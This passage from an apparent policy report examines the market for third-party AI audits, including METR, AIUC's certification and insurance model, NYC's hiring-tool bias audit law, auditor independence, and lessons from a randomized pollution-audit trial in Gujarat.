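These institutes could still supply people. If a tenth of the British institute's 100 technical staff left each year to join or found audit firms, the field would gain ten people a year, and it needs about twelve for six AAL-2 audits. The leavers would bring experience of testing several developers' models, and some would already have security clearance. A start-up led by former government testers would also find it easier to show the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires.

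Officials who leave government to found audit firms face some obstacles. They can't reuse one developer's secrets when they audit another, and British rules can require civil servants to get approval for an outside job. Developers can also outbid a new firm for them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic. Christiano worked at the same institute after founding the organisation that produced METR, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. A government that wanted its testers to found audit firms could offer them early contracts, since they would otherwise be taking a large financial risk on a market with six customers.

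### The industry's plan for its own testing body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new standards body for AI (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). In his essay, he proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and argued that testing frontier models needs a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members, that writes rules for American brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them.

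Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing an AI safety standards body before Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

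The lack of government oversight makes the comparison with FINRA misleading. The US securities regulator supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and a broker can't leave FINRA and keep trading with the public. An AI company could leave a voluntary body at any time, and some may never join. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

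Its effect on private auditors would depend on which jobs it took on.

| Job | Effect on private auditors |
|---|---|
| Writing criteria | They could all audit against the same benchmark, though the audited companies would have paid for it |
| Testing models itself | They would lose much of the technical work and compete with the body for staff |
| Approving auditors | New firms could earn a recognised credential, but the developers would influence who got one |
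| Hiring auditors for its members | They would have one large customer, and a developer could no longer pick its own auditor |

The talks have included testing models before release, so private firms have most reason to worry about the second job. If the body hired 30 specialists at $500,000 each, it would cost $15 million a year, a small sum for three of the world's richest AI companies. But METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff, so the body could hire much of the available talent in its first year.

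If an industry body tested the models, private auditors might keep the rest of the work. FINRA examines American brokers, but they still hire outside accountants to audit their accounts. Similarly, an accounting firm could rely partly on the industry body's test results and concentrate on governance, release records and security. It would first have to decide how far to trust tests from a body that its client helps to fund. The Illinois statute would probably also preserve some demand for private auditors, because an organisation that belongs to the developers would struggle to qualify as an independent third party.

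Testing alone also doesn't give anyone the power to make a company act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the faults they find. An industry body could impose that duty on its members by contract, which METR can't do, but it might not enforce the contract against a company that funds it.

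### Turning a research group into an audit firm

METR calls its work evaluations, incident investigations and assessments. To sell audits, it would first need insurance against lawsuits, which fees would not easily pay for. If METR carried out all six AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, it would earn $6 million, less than its 2025 budget even before the cost of insurance. It would have to charge much more or continue to rely on donors. The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors would probably help non-profits most, because they have the least money to defend themselves.

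An audit firm also needs procedures that produce comparable results. METR has spent six days at one company and eleven weeks at another, with different questions, access and rights to publish. Such variation is sensible for research, where each study should improve on the last. Customers comparing two developers would need both to undergo the same core tests in the same year. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said of evaluators at Anthropic that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

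METR would find it harder to expand. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups already struggle to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. Annual audits have fixed deadlines, so an auditor can't postpone one to study a more interesting incident. Larger teams would also put more secrets at risk. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. In 2026 attackers nonetheless stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but developers will expect an auditor to withstand more capable attackers.

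The largest change would be a duty to report. A developer can currently end METR's access and redact its evidence, and in at least one case the developer could have blocked publication. An auditor must be able to deliver an adverse opinion that the client can't suppress. Trade secrets make full publication unrealistic, but the developer could give the unredacted report to a regulator, who could check whether the public version was fair.

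A research group that became an auditor would lose some of its freedom. Its staff would spend more of the year tracing approvals and repeating last year's tests, and some would leave, since many joined to do research. The group might avoid awkward new questions because it had no agreed method for answering them. It could also lose companies' voluntary cooperation, as engineers may talk less openly to someone who has to report what they say. METR's most valuable findings have come from work that no standard yet describes, and an annual compliance audit would leave less time for such work.

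The group could avoid much of this by creating a separate company for audits. In 2012, Underwriters Laboratories moved its testing business into a for-profit company under a non-profit parent, which still does safety research. METR was once part of another organisation. A separate audit company could buy insurance, hire accountants, sell shares to investors and pay the non-profit to design tests. The two would need different managers and a rule against research staff softening their findings to protect the company's clients.

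Individual researchers can also take their skills elsewhere without waiting for their employer to convert. Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer and still a member of its board, co-founded AIUC. That route is quicker, but it takes experienced people away from the non-profits, which are already short of them.

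## Commercial start-ups that audit AI

Rajiv Dattani left the staff of METR, which is funded by donations, to co-found AIUC, which needs customers. Because there are so few frontier developers, most AI audit start-ups sell to businesses that build or use ordinary AI products. These start-ups mostly grew out of insurance, security testing, discrimination testing or an older inspection company, and their reports still reflect those origins.

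| Origin | Examples | Usual customers | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | AIUC | Companies that sell AI agents | A certificate that the agent met a standard, with test results |
| Security testing | Irregular, Mindgard | AI developers and companies with AI products | A list of attacks that worked |
| Discrimination testing | Eticas, Holistic AI | Employers and makers of hiring software | Figures on how often the software favours each group |
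| Older inspection companies | TÜV AI.Lab | Inspectors and makers of regulated products | Criteria and test methods, but no audit opinion |

### AIUC and its standard for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which now offers a joint certification with the AICPA, launched publicly in July 2025. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, founded it with Dattani and Brandon Wang, the chief technology officer. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million in a round led by the investor Nat Friedman, and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, had also invested. These ties would make it hard for AIUC to be seen as independent if it ever audited Anthropic. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026.

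The company's standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Kvist and Dattani explained how they test against it in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in AIUC.

AIUC first compares the customer's existing safeguards with each requirement, to work out how much must change and what to charge. The price ranges from five to six figures, and rises with the number of ways the product could go wrong. AIUC draws its tests from a database of real incidents and published research. For instance, Air Canada's chatbot once invented a refund policy, so AIUC checks whether a customer service agent makes up terms that would cost its owner money. For each kind of harm, the standard sets out the safeguards a company needs, such as a filter that catches unsupported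 answers. AIUC then attacks the agent, usually over several rounds, to see whether the safeguards work.

A certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. A company that already has some AI governance can get certified in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

AIUC does the testing and issues the certificate, but a separate auditor examines the company's code, settings, logs and policies. Schellman was the first firm AIUC authorised to do this. Sensiba names four others besides itself: Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Sensiba's own accreditation was provisional at first and became full in November (Sensiba, 2026). Britain's BSI also offers to audit a customer's policies and controls. Several of these firms are accountants or certifiers, so AIUC has added technical testing to the existing professions more than it has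 competed with them.

One certified customer is Fieldguide, which sells AI agents for audit and advisory work and already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) mentions thousands of hostile test scenarios. It also quotes Avani Desai of Schellman calling the testing some of the most rigorous her firm had seen in its AI governance work. Financial auditors seldom praise a client in the client's own publicity, because readers may then doubt that the audit was thorough.

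AIUC-1's requirements are much weaker for frontier risks. Under its society heading, a company must "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. That is reasonable for a chatbot that handles refunds. Dattani thinks the same method could check whether the developer of a frontier model does the safety testing it promises, but AIUC would need much stronger tests for weapons and sabotage before its certificate meant anything for frontier models.

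### How a certificate leads to insurance

Many of the companies that want a certificate also want insurance, and AIUC sells both. In February 2026 it issued what it calls the first insurance policy for an AI agent, to ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. The policy covers leaked data and financial losses from false statements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Gallin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*, reports that whether a company can get cover, and at what price, depends on the audit.

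AIUC plans to work as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on insurers' behalf. Established insurers pay the claims, and AIUC's pay will depend on how much profit those insurers make from the policies.

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there have been few claims about AI agents. AIUC offers its test results instead. In its simplest form, the calculation would be

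expected yearly loss = *N* × *p* × *c*

where *N* is the number of conversations the agent has in a year, *p* is the share that go wrong and *c* is the average cost of each failure. If an agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts *p* below about 1 in 1,000. With a million conversations a year and a cost of $100 per failure, the insurer should expect to lose no more than about $100,000.

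*p* is the least reliable of these numbers. Most people who talk to a refund chatbot aren't trying to trick it, so hostile tests can make ordinary losses look larger than they are. But a thief who finds a new trick may succeed every time. Unlike fires in different cities, failures could also come all at once, because many companies build their agents on the same few models. A new attack on one model could bring claims from dozens of companies in a week.

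The cap on the policy matters more for AI safety. A disaster that would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost to society of $1 million a year. An insurer whose policy is capped at $50 million expects to pay only $5,000 a year, so it has little reason to demand expensive precautions. Insurance gives good incentives when losses are frequent enough to price and small enough for the insurer to cover. Even an interviewer supportive of AIUC accepted that the market may be unable to insure the largest risks from AI.

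Demand for AI insurance could still grow quickly. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for claims caused by AI, according to S&P Global, which cites the Financial Times. A company whose general policy no longer covers these claims may have to buy a separate AI policy and prove to the new insurer that its products are safe. AIUC already has competitors. Testudo insures AI liability, and Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents* describes a start-up that combines insurance with continuous measurement of an agent's risk.

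Start-up founders had mixed reactions to AIUC when it launched, according to *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025).

### Whether one company should write the standard, certify and insure

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the security specialist Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. The obvious comparison is with credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate bonds. A bank could take its business elsewhere if it disliked a rating, and the agencies gave high ratings to many of the bonds that failed in 2008.

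Kvist answers that rating agencies risked only their reputations, while AIUC loses income if the agents it certifies cause large claims. If its judgement is poor, insurers will stop working with it and AIUC will fail.

This is a good partial answer, but the incentive is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a customer pays AIUC $100,000 for a certificate, and AIUC would earn another $30,000 from that customer's insurance in a good year. AIUC receives the $100,000 whatever happens. A bad claim could cost it the $30,000, but the insurers pay the claim itself. The threat that insurers will leave is more serious, though they may do so only after years of losses. If a customer takes the certificate without the insurance, AIUC loses nothing directly when the agent fails.

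AIUC also helps some customers to pass. Dattani said one had only two or three employees when it signed up, and that AIUC helped it put the required security measures in place and fix the faults found in testing. Accountants can't do this for a client and then give an opinion on the result.

The history of electrical safety, which Kvist cites as a precedent, supports part of AIUC's design. Fire insurers faced growing losses in the 1890s as American cities installed electric lighting. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, came to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair. The next year, with insurers' backing, he opened a small testing laboratory there, which became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. The laboratory successfully combined three roles by writing safety standards, testing products against them and letting makers of approved products use its label. Within about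 two decades, manufacturers' fees had largely replaced the insurers' subsidies.

But Underwriters Laboratories was a non-profit that served fire insurers as a group. It sold no insurance, so it had no policies to promote, and it had no shareholders expecting a return. The insurers covered so much of the market that a manufacturer could hardly avoid their requirements, whereas a company that fails AIUC's tests can buy a different certificate or go without.

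The easiest improvement would be for an outside body to accredit the auditors instead of AIUC. The accreditation body that observed Schellman's ISO/IEC 42001 work, or one like it, could do this and also check AIUC's own testers. AIUC would still have a financial interest in avoiding claims. Rival insurers could provide a second check without any new rules. If Testudo or Harbor charged less to insure agents with an AIUC-1 certificate, that would suggest the certificate predicts lower losses, because neither insurer gains from promoting it.

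Even then, buyers would need to check what a certificate covers. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product, tools and data to include. He advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

### Security-testing firms

Security-testing start-ups attack a customer's AI system to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Irregular, which Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in Israel as Pattern Labs, is one of the few start-ups of any kind with frontier developers among its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its tests of how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular announced $80 million in funding in September 2025, so investors evidently expect a market of more than six audits a year.

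Mindgard sells to a wider range of companies. It grew out of Peter Garraghan's research at Lancaster University in Britain and offers software that automatically attacks AI products. In *AIUC-1 Explained*, Mindgard welcomes AIUC-1 as filling a gap in existing frameworks. The company would benefit from any standard that made more companies pay for adversarial testing. Other testers have helped shape AIUC-1. Dattani lists Haize Labs, Gray Swan and Virtue AI among the firms that advise AIUC. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

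A security tester's report normally lists the attacks that worked, how serious each one is and how to prevent it. As with other red-teaming, a report that lists no successful attacks doesn't show that the system is safe. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Kvist's interviewer mentioned, human attackers eventually got past every defence they attacked.

Kvist agreed that there is no obvious point at which to stop testing. In practice, he said, the amount of testing depends on how much assurance people want and what they will pay for it, as in the rest of cybersecurity. That rule is sensible for a bank, which would bear most of the losses itself, but poor for a frontier developer, because a dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the company who had no say in the testing budget.

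Many of these firms also sell tools that fix the problems they find, so they would have to choose between auditing a company and selling it those tools.

### Bias auditors and New York City's hiring law

Firms that test software for discrimination are the only AI auditors that a law has required companies to hire. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

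The core of the audit is the impact ratio, which the auditor calculates by dividing the share of each group's candidates that the tool selects by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate could still sue under other laws.

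When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can miss serious bias. They work for Holistic AI, a London company that audits such tools. In an invented example, a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1. The employer interviews the top 20 scorers, 18 men and 2 women. Men were nine times as likely to get an interview, but the audit would show no difference.

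The city also left auditors to decide some basic questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or how to interpret the evidence. Some firms do more than the law requires, and their customers pay for the extra work even though the law doesn't reward it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who publish their own audits under the law, adds governance and risk assessment to the required calculation.

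Eticas, a company founded by Gemma Galdon Clavell, automated only the minimum audit that New York City's Local Law 144 requires of AI hiring tools. Its software, ITACA_144, adapts the company's broader method to that law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that this work exposed problems with the law's metrics, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data. Automation makes the audits cheaper and more consistent. But once software can produce everything the law requires, an auditing firm gains little from employing people who could find more problems.

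### What happened when researchers looked for the audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job applicants could find the documents that the law was supposed to produce. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law, because an employer is exempt if it uses no such tool or if the tool plays too small a part in its decisions to count. But the employer makes that judgement itself and doesn't have to explain it, so outsiders can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. An employer with a bad ratio also has a strong motive to decide that it is exempt, since publishing the ratio would help anyone who wanted to sue.

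In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

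The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. According to the Comptroller's statement (reproduced in 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), applicants often didn't know that AI had screened them, so they couldn't complain about it. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

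The results are discouraging but incomplete evidence on whether a mandate creates good auditors. The students and the Comptroller looked mainly at whether employers complied, and neither measured how often auditors got the answer wrong. The law requires an auditor to be impartial and to have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker. But it doesn't require a qualification, and fines start at no more than $500. Careful auditors have no official way to distinguish themselves from careless ones, and many employers have concluded that they don't need an auditor at all.

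Illinois has avoided some of these mistakes. Everyone will know which developers have more than $500 million in revenue, so a frontier developer can't quietly exempt itself, and the fines are far larger than New York's. But as in New York, it is unclear whether anybody checks the quality of the audits.

### How a mandate worked for accountants

American accountants benefited much more from their own mandate. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. Congress had considered giving the job to government auditors. Arthur Carter, who spoke for New York's accountants at a Senate hearing, argued that the private profession could do it, and legislators agreed. The work became a permanent source of income for accounting firms.

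Congress's requirement that companies have their accounts audited differed from Local Law 144 in three important ways. The states already licensed accountants, and most large listed companies already employed them, so Congress was extending an existing practice. The new Securities and Exchange Commission could stop a company from selling shares if its accounts were inadequate, a much heavier penalty than a $500 fine. And investors could sue an accountant who had certified false figures.

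Good auditing methods still took longer to develop than the market for audits. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had recorded about $19 million of inventory and customer debts that didn't exist. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had approved the accounts for years without counting the inventory or writing to the customers, because ordinary practice didn't require either. Accountants were already a licensed profession with decades of experience, but they made both checks standard only after the scandal, in 1939.

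AI auditors have no licence, and what they audit changes faster than a drug company's warehouse. California's registry should at least make it easier to trace a failed audit to the firm responsible and find that firm's other clients.

### What a new firm needs

A firm that wants to audit a frontier developer first needs the developer to give it access to unreleased models, and the developer has good reason to choose people who have already kept its secrets. A new firm can start with customers that have fewer secrets to protect. AIUC's early customers included Ada and Intercom, which make customer service agents; Cognition, which makes coding agents; and Recraft, which makes image-generation tools.

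Reputation is harder to get, because a certificate has to convince the audited company's own customers. Suppose a software company has ten prospective buyers, each worth $100,000. A certificate from a famous firm would convince eight of them, and one from an unknown firm would convince three, even if the unknown firm did better work. If the famous firm charges $100,000, the software company comes out $700,000 ahead. With the unknown firm, it would gain only $300,000 even if the audit were free. Established firms therefore keep winning business whether or not they understand AI best.

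Most start-ups therefore rely on the reputations of others. AIUC relies on those of the AICPA, its auditors and a group of corporate security chiefs, which grew from more than 60 members in Schellman's announcement to more than 250 in Sensiba's. TÜV AI.Lab has a trusted name because the TÜV companies set it up as a joint venture. A joint venture can also use its parent companies' insurance, laboratories and accreditation experience, but it has to consult owners who may not want it to compete with them.

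In most US states, licensed accountants must own the majority of any firm that gives audit opinions, so a start-up owned mainly by investors can't sign a SOC 2 report. It has to work with a firm that can, which is one reason to expect more partnerships like AIUC's with the AICPA.

Liability cover may be the hardest requirement for a start-up to meet. A start-up with $15 million in the bank couldn't pay a $50 million claim on its own, and an audit protects an injured customer less if the auditor can't pay damages. Yet insurers that want to stop covering AI products are unlikely to offer generous cover to the firms that audit them. Insurers do cover the AI agents of AIUC's customers, but that cover doesn't protect an auditor who is sued for approving one.

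A start-up also needs repeat customers. If it has 40 employees who cost $300,000 each per year, it needs annual revenue of $12 million, or the fees from 120 certificates at $100,000 each. It could probably sell that many to the thousands of companies selling AI agents, particularly if their customers ask for a new certificate every year. It could not earn that much from six frontier developers buying basic audits. The $40 million that AIUC has raised would sustain a firm of that size for just over three years without revenue.

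### When someone buys the auditor

Investors in a start-up eventually want their money back, usually by selling the company. Whether an auditor's work stays useful to outsiders after the sale depends on the buyer.

AI developers have bought or hired several teams that test AI. In August 2025 the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, a British company whose tools helped businesses evaluate language models, joined Anthropic. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes widely used software for finding weaknesses in AI applications. Neither company was an audit firm, and their tools may well make the developers' products safer. But Promptfoo's staff can no longer give an independent opinion on OpenAI, and other developers may hesitate to give them access to an unreleased model.

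Large technology companies have also bought such start-ups. Cisco agreed in 2024 to acquire Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models and sold protection for them. The testing continues, but mostly as a feature of Cisco's security products.

In January 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, a London AI company that had worked on safety for the British government and for AI developers. This is the closest recent case to an audit firm buying such a company. Later in the year Accenture was one of the outside evaluators working with Anthropic. A parent like Accenture can give a small specialist clients, insurance and a name that boards recognise, but its other business can create conflicts of interest. Accenture also helps companies to install AI systems, so Faculty's team may now have to check whether a colleague built the system it is testing.

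An accounting firm that bought a start-up would have to check its clients even more carefully for conflicts of interest. If the start-up sold monitoring software to a company whose accounts the new parent audits, one of the two would probably have to give up the work. There are only four very large accounting firms, and developers already use them for accounts, tax or advice, so a purchase by one of them could exclude a start-up from much of the frontier market it hoped to enter.

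Contracts can limit the damage to a developer when its auditor is sold. The auditor could promise several months' notice of a change of owner, and agree to hand its evidence to a successor if the new owner has a conflict of interest. Without such a clause, a sale in the autumn could leave the developer looking for another auditor just before its yearly Illinois audit, when the few qualified teams are already busy.

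## Keeping auditors independent and checking their work

An auditor can lose its independence even if its owners stay the same for decades, because its client usually decides whether to hire it again. Accountants call an auditor independent in fact if only the evidence influences its conclusions, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, well-informed outsider would have no cause to doubt this. An evaluator with close friends at a developer might judge the company's models fairly, but outsiders couldn't tell, which is why METR's social ties caused a dispute. Most rules on independence restrict visible ties, such as shareholdings and family relationships, because nobody can inspect an auditor's motives.

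### Why an auditor might soften a finding

The usual argument against the auditee-pays model has four premises: the company chooses its auditor and can replace it, the company prefers favourable findings, the auditor wants to keep the client, and the auditor can soften a finding without anyone noticing.

Both the Illinois law and the White House accord let the developer choose its auditor. Developers usually benefit from a lenient audit, but there are exceptions. A harsh report helps a developer that wants to find weaknesses before attackers do, though that developer would prefer to keep the report private. A developer that has to convince a sceptical insurer may want an auditor with a reputation for toughness.

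Defenders of the model dispute the third premise, arguing that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers some evidence on both sides. It cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the one paid by companies probably had more business at stake. But the paper also reports signs that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices, even in a badly corrupted market.

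How much an auditor can soften a finding depends on the claim it is checking. It can do little to soften a count of releases that skipped a safety review, but it has far more room when it judges whether a model would give "serious help" to a weapon-maker.

An auditor that cared only about money would soften a finding if

*F* > *q* × *L*

where *F* is the profit it would lose by reporting honestly, *q* is the chance that somebody exposes it and *L* is what exposure would cost. Suppose a client brings in $200,000 of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five years, so *F* is $1 million. If exposure would cost the auditor $10 million in fines and lost business, softening pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. That chance is probably low for AI audits, because hardly anyone repeats them.

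Few auditors consciously make this calculation. Duflo and colleagues also cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that were the whole explanation, changing how auditors are hired and paid would do little good. A trial in India tested whether such changes help.

### The trial in Gujarat

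Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

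Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
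- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the back-check readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

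The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one. The same people could therefore be much more truthful when their incentives changed, so incompetence alone does not explain the old system's failures.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely, which is a bad sign for Illinois, where the largest fine is small for a frontier developer.

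The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Gujarat nevertheless extended the reforms. J-PAL reports that since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state and plants have paid a fixed price.

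### Using the Gujarat reforms with only a few clients

Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of auditing firms. The market for frontier AI audits has six likely customers and very few qualified firms, so some of Gujarat's reforms would be harder to copy in that market than in the market for audits of ordinary business AI.

| Reform | Ordinary business AI | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
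| Random assignment | Easy, with thousands of clients | Possible with three or four qualified firms |
| Payment from a common pool | Possible, but someone must collect many small fees | Easy, with six payers |
| Back-checks | Easy where the audit produces a number | Possible for tests and records, harder for judgements |
| Pay for accuracy | Possible where back-checks are reliable | Risky, because there is often no agreed right answer |

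Suppose four firms can audit a frontier developer, and each has a conflict of interest with two of the six companies. On average, each company would still have two or three eligible auditors. Choosing the auditor at random would prevent the company from picking the more lenient one, even if only two were eligible.

The assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year in complex markets, where a new auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client. A three-year term would save the developer from explaining its systems to a new team every year, and the auditor wouldn't have to worry about dismissal during that time.

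At least one developer accepts part of this idea. In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal for federal regulation that included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that each large developer would also have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. An evaluator paid by the developer has a financial tie, so the proposal would work better if evaluators were paid from a common pool.

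Back-checks would take relatively little work. Repeating a fifth of an 80-person-week AAL-2 audit would take 16 person-weeks, or 96 for all six developers, which would add two or three people to the twelve needed for the audits. The checks would be more reliable than Gujarat's in one respect, because a factory's emissions change from week to week while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested. But the second team would have to come from the same small community as the first, so its members might be the first team's friends or rivals.

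Paying auditors for accuracy is the least suitable reform for audits of frontier AI. Paying them for each fault they found would encourage them to exaggerate, and paying them for agreeing with the people who recheck their work would encourage them to guess what those people would say.

All four reforms would suit a law like New York City's on hiring software. The city could assign the auditors, collect a standard fee and recalculate a sample of impact ratios from the employers' data.

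### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors, but they don't recommend any yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. In January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year. That December, the White House accord's signatories were still due to hire their own auditors.

Insurers are good candidates to pay for audits because they lose money if an auditor misses a serious fault. But an insurer whose policy caps its losses has little reason to pay for an audit of catastrophic risks. The banks and hospitals that buy frontier models also want accurate audits, though each would prefer that another customer paid. Donors already support METR, so it doesn't depend on client fees, but a donor can change its priorities or have strong opinions about AI.

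A levy would be the simplest way to fund frontier audits. If each of the six companies had only $500 million in revenue, the level at which the Illinois duty begins, a levy of 0.2% would raise $6 million, enough for six AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimated price. The auditors' independence would depend largely on who spent the money. A public body could assign auditors without asking the developers, whereas a body run jointly by the developers would still answer to them as a group.

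An auditor funded entirely by a levy would still need a legal right of access, because without one it might soften its report so the company would let it back in.

### Arthur Andersen and firms that also sell advice

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose Enron. But Enron was one of the most important clients of Andersen's Houston office, and the career of the partner in charge depended heavily on keeping it. A rule based only on a whole firm's income would not have detected this dependence.

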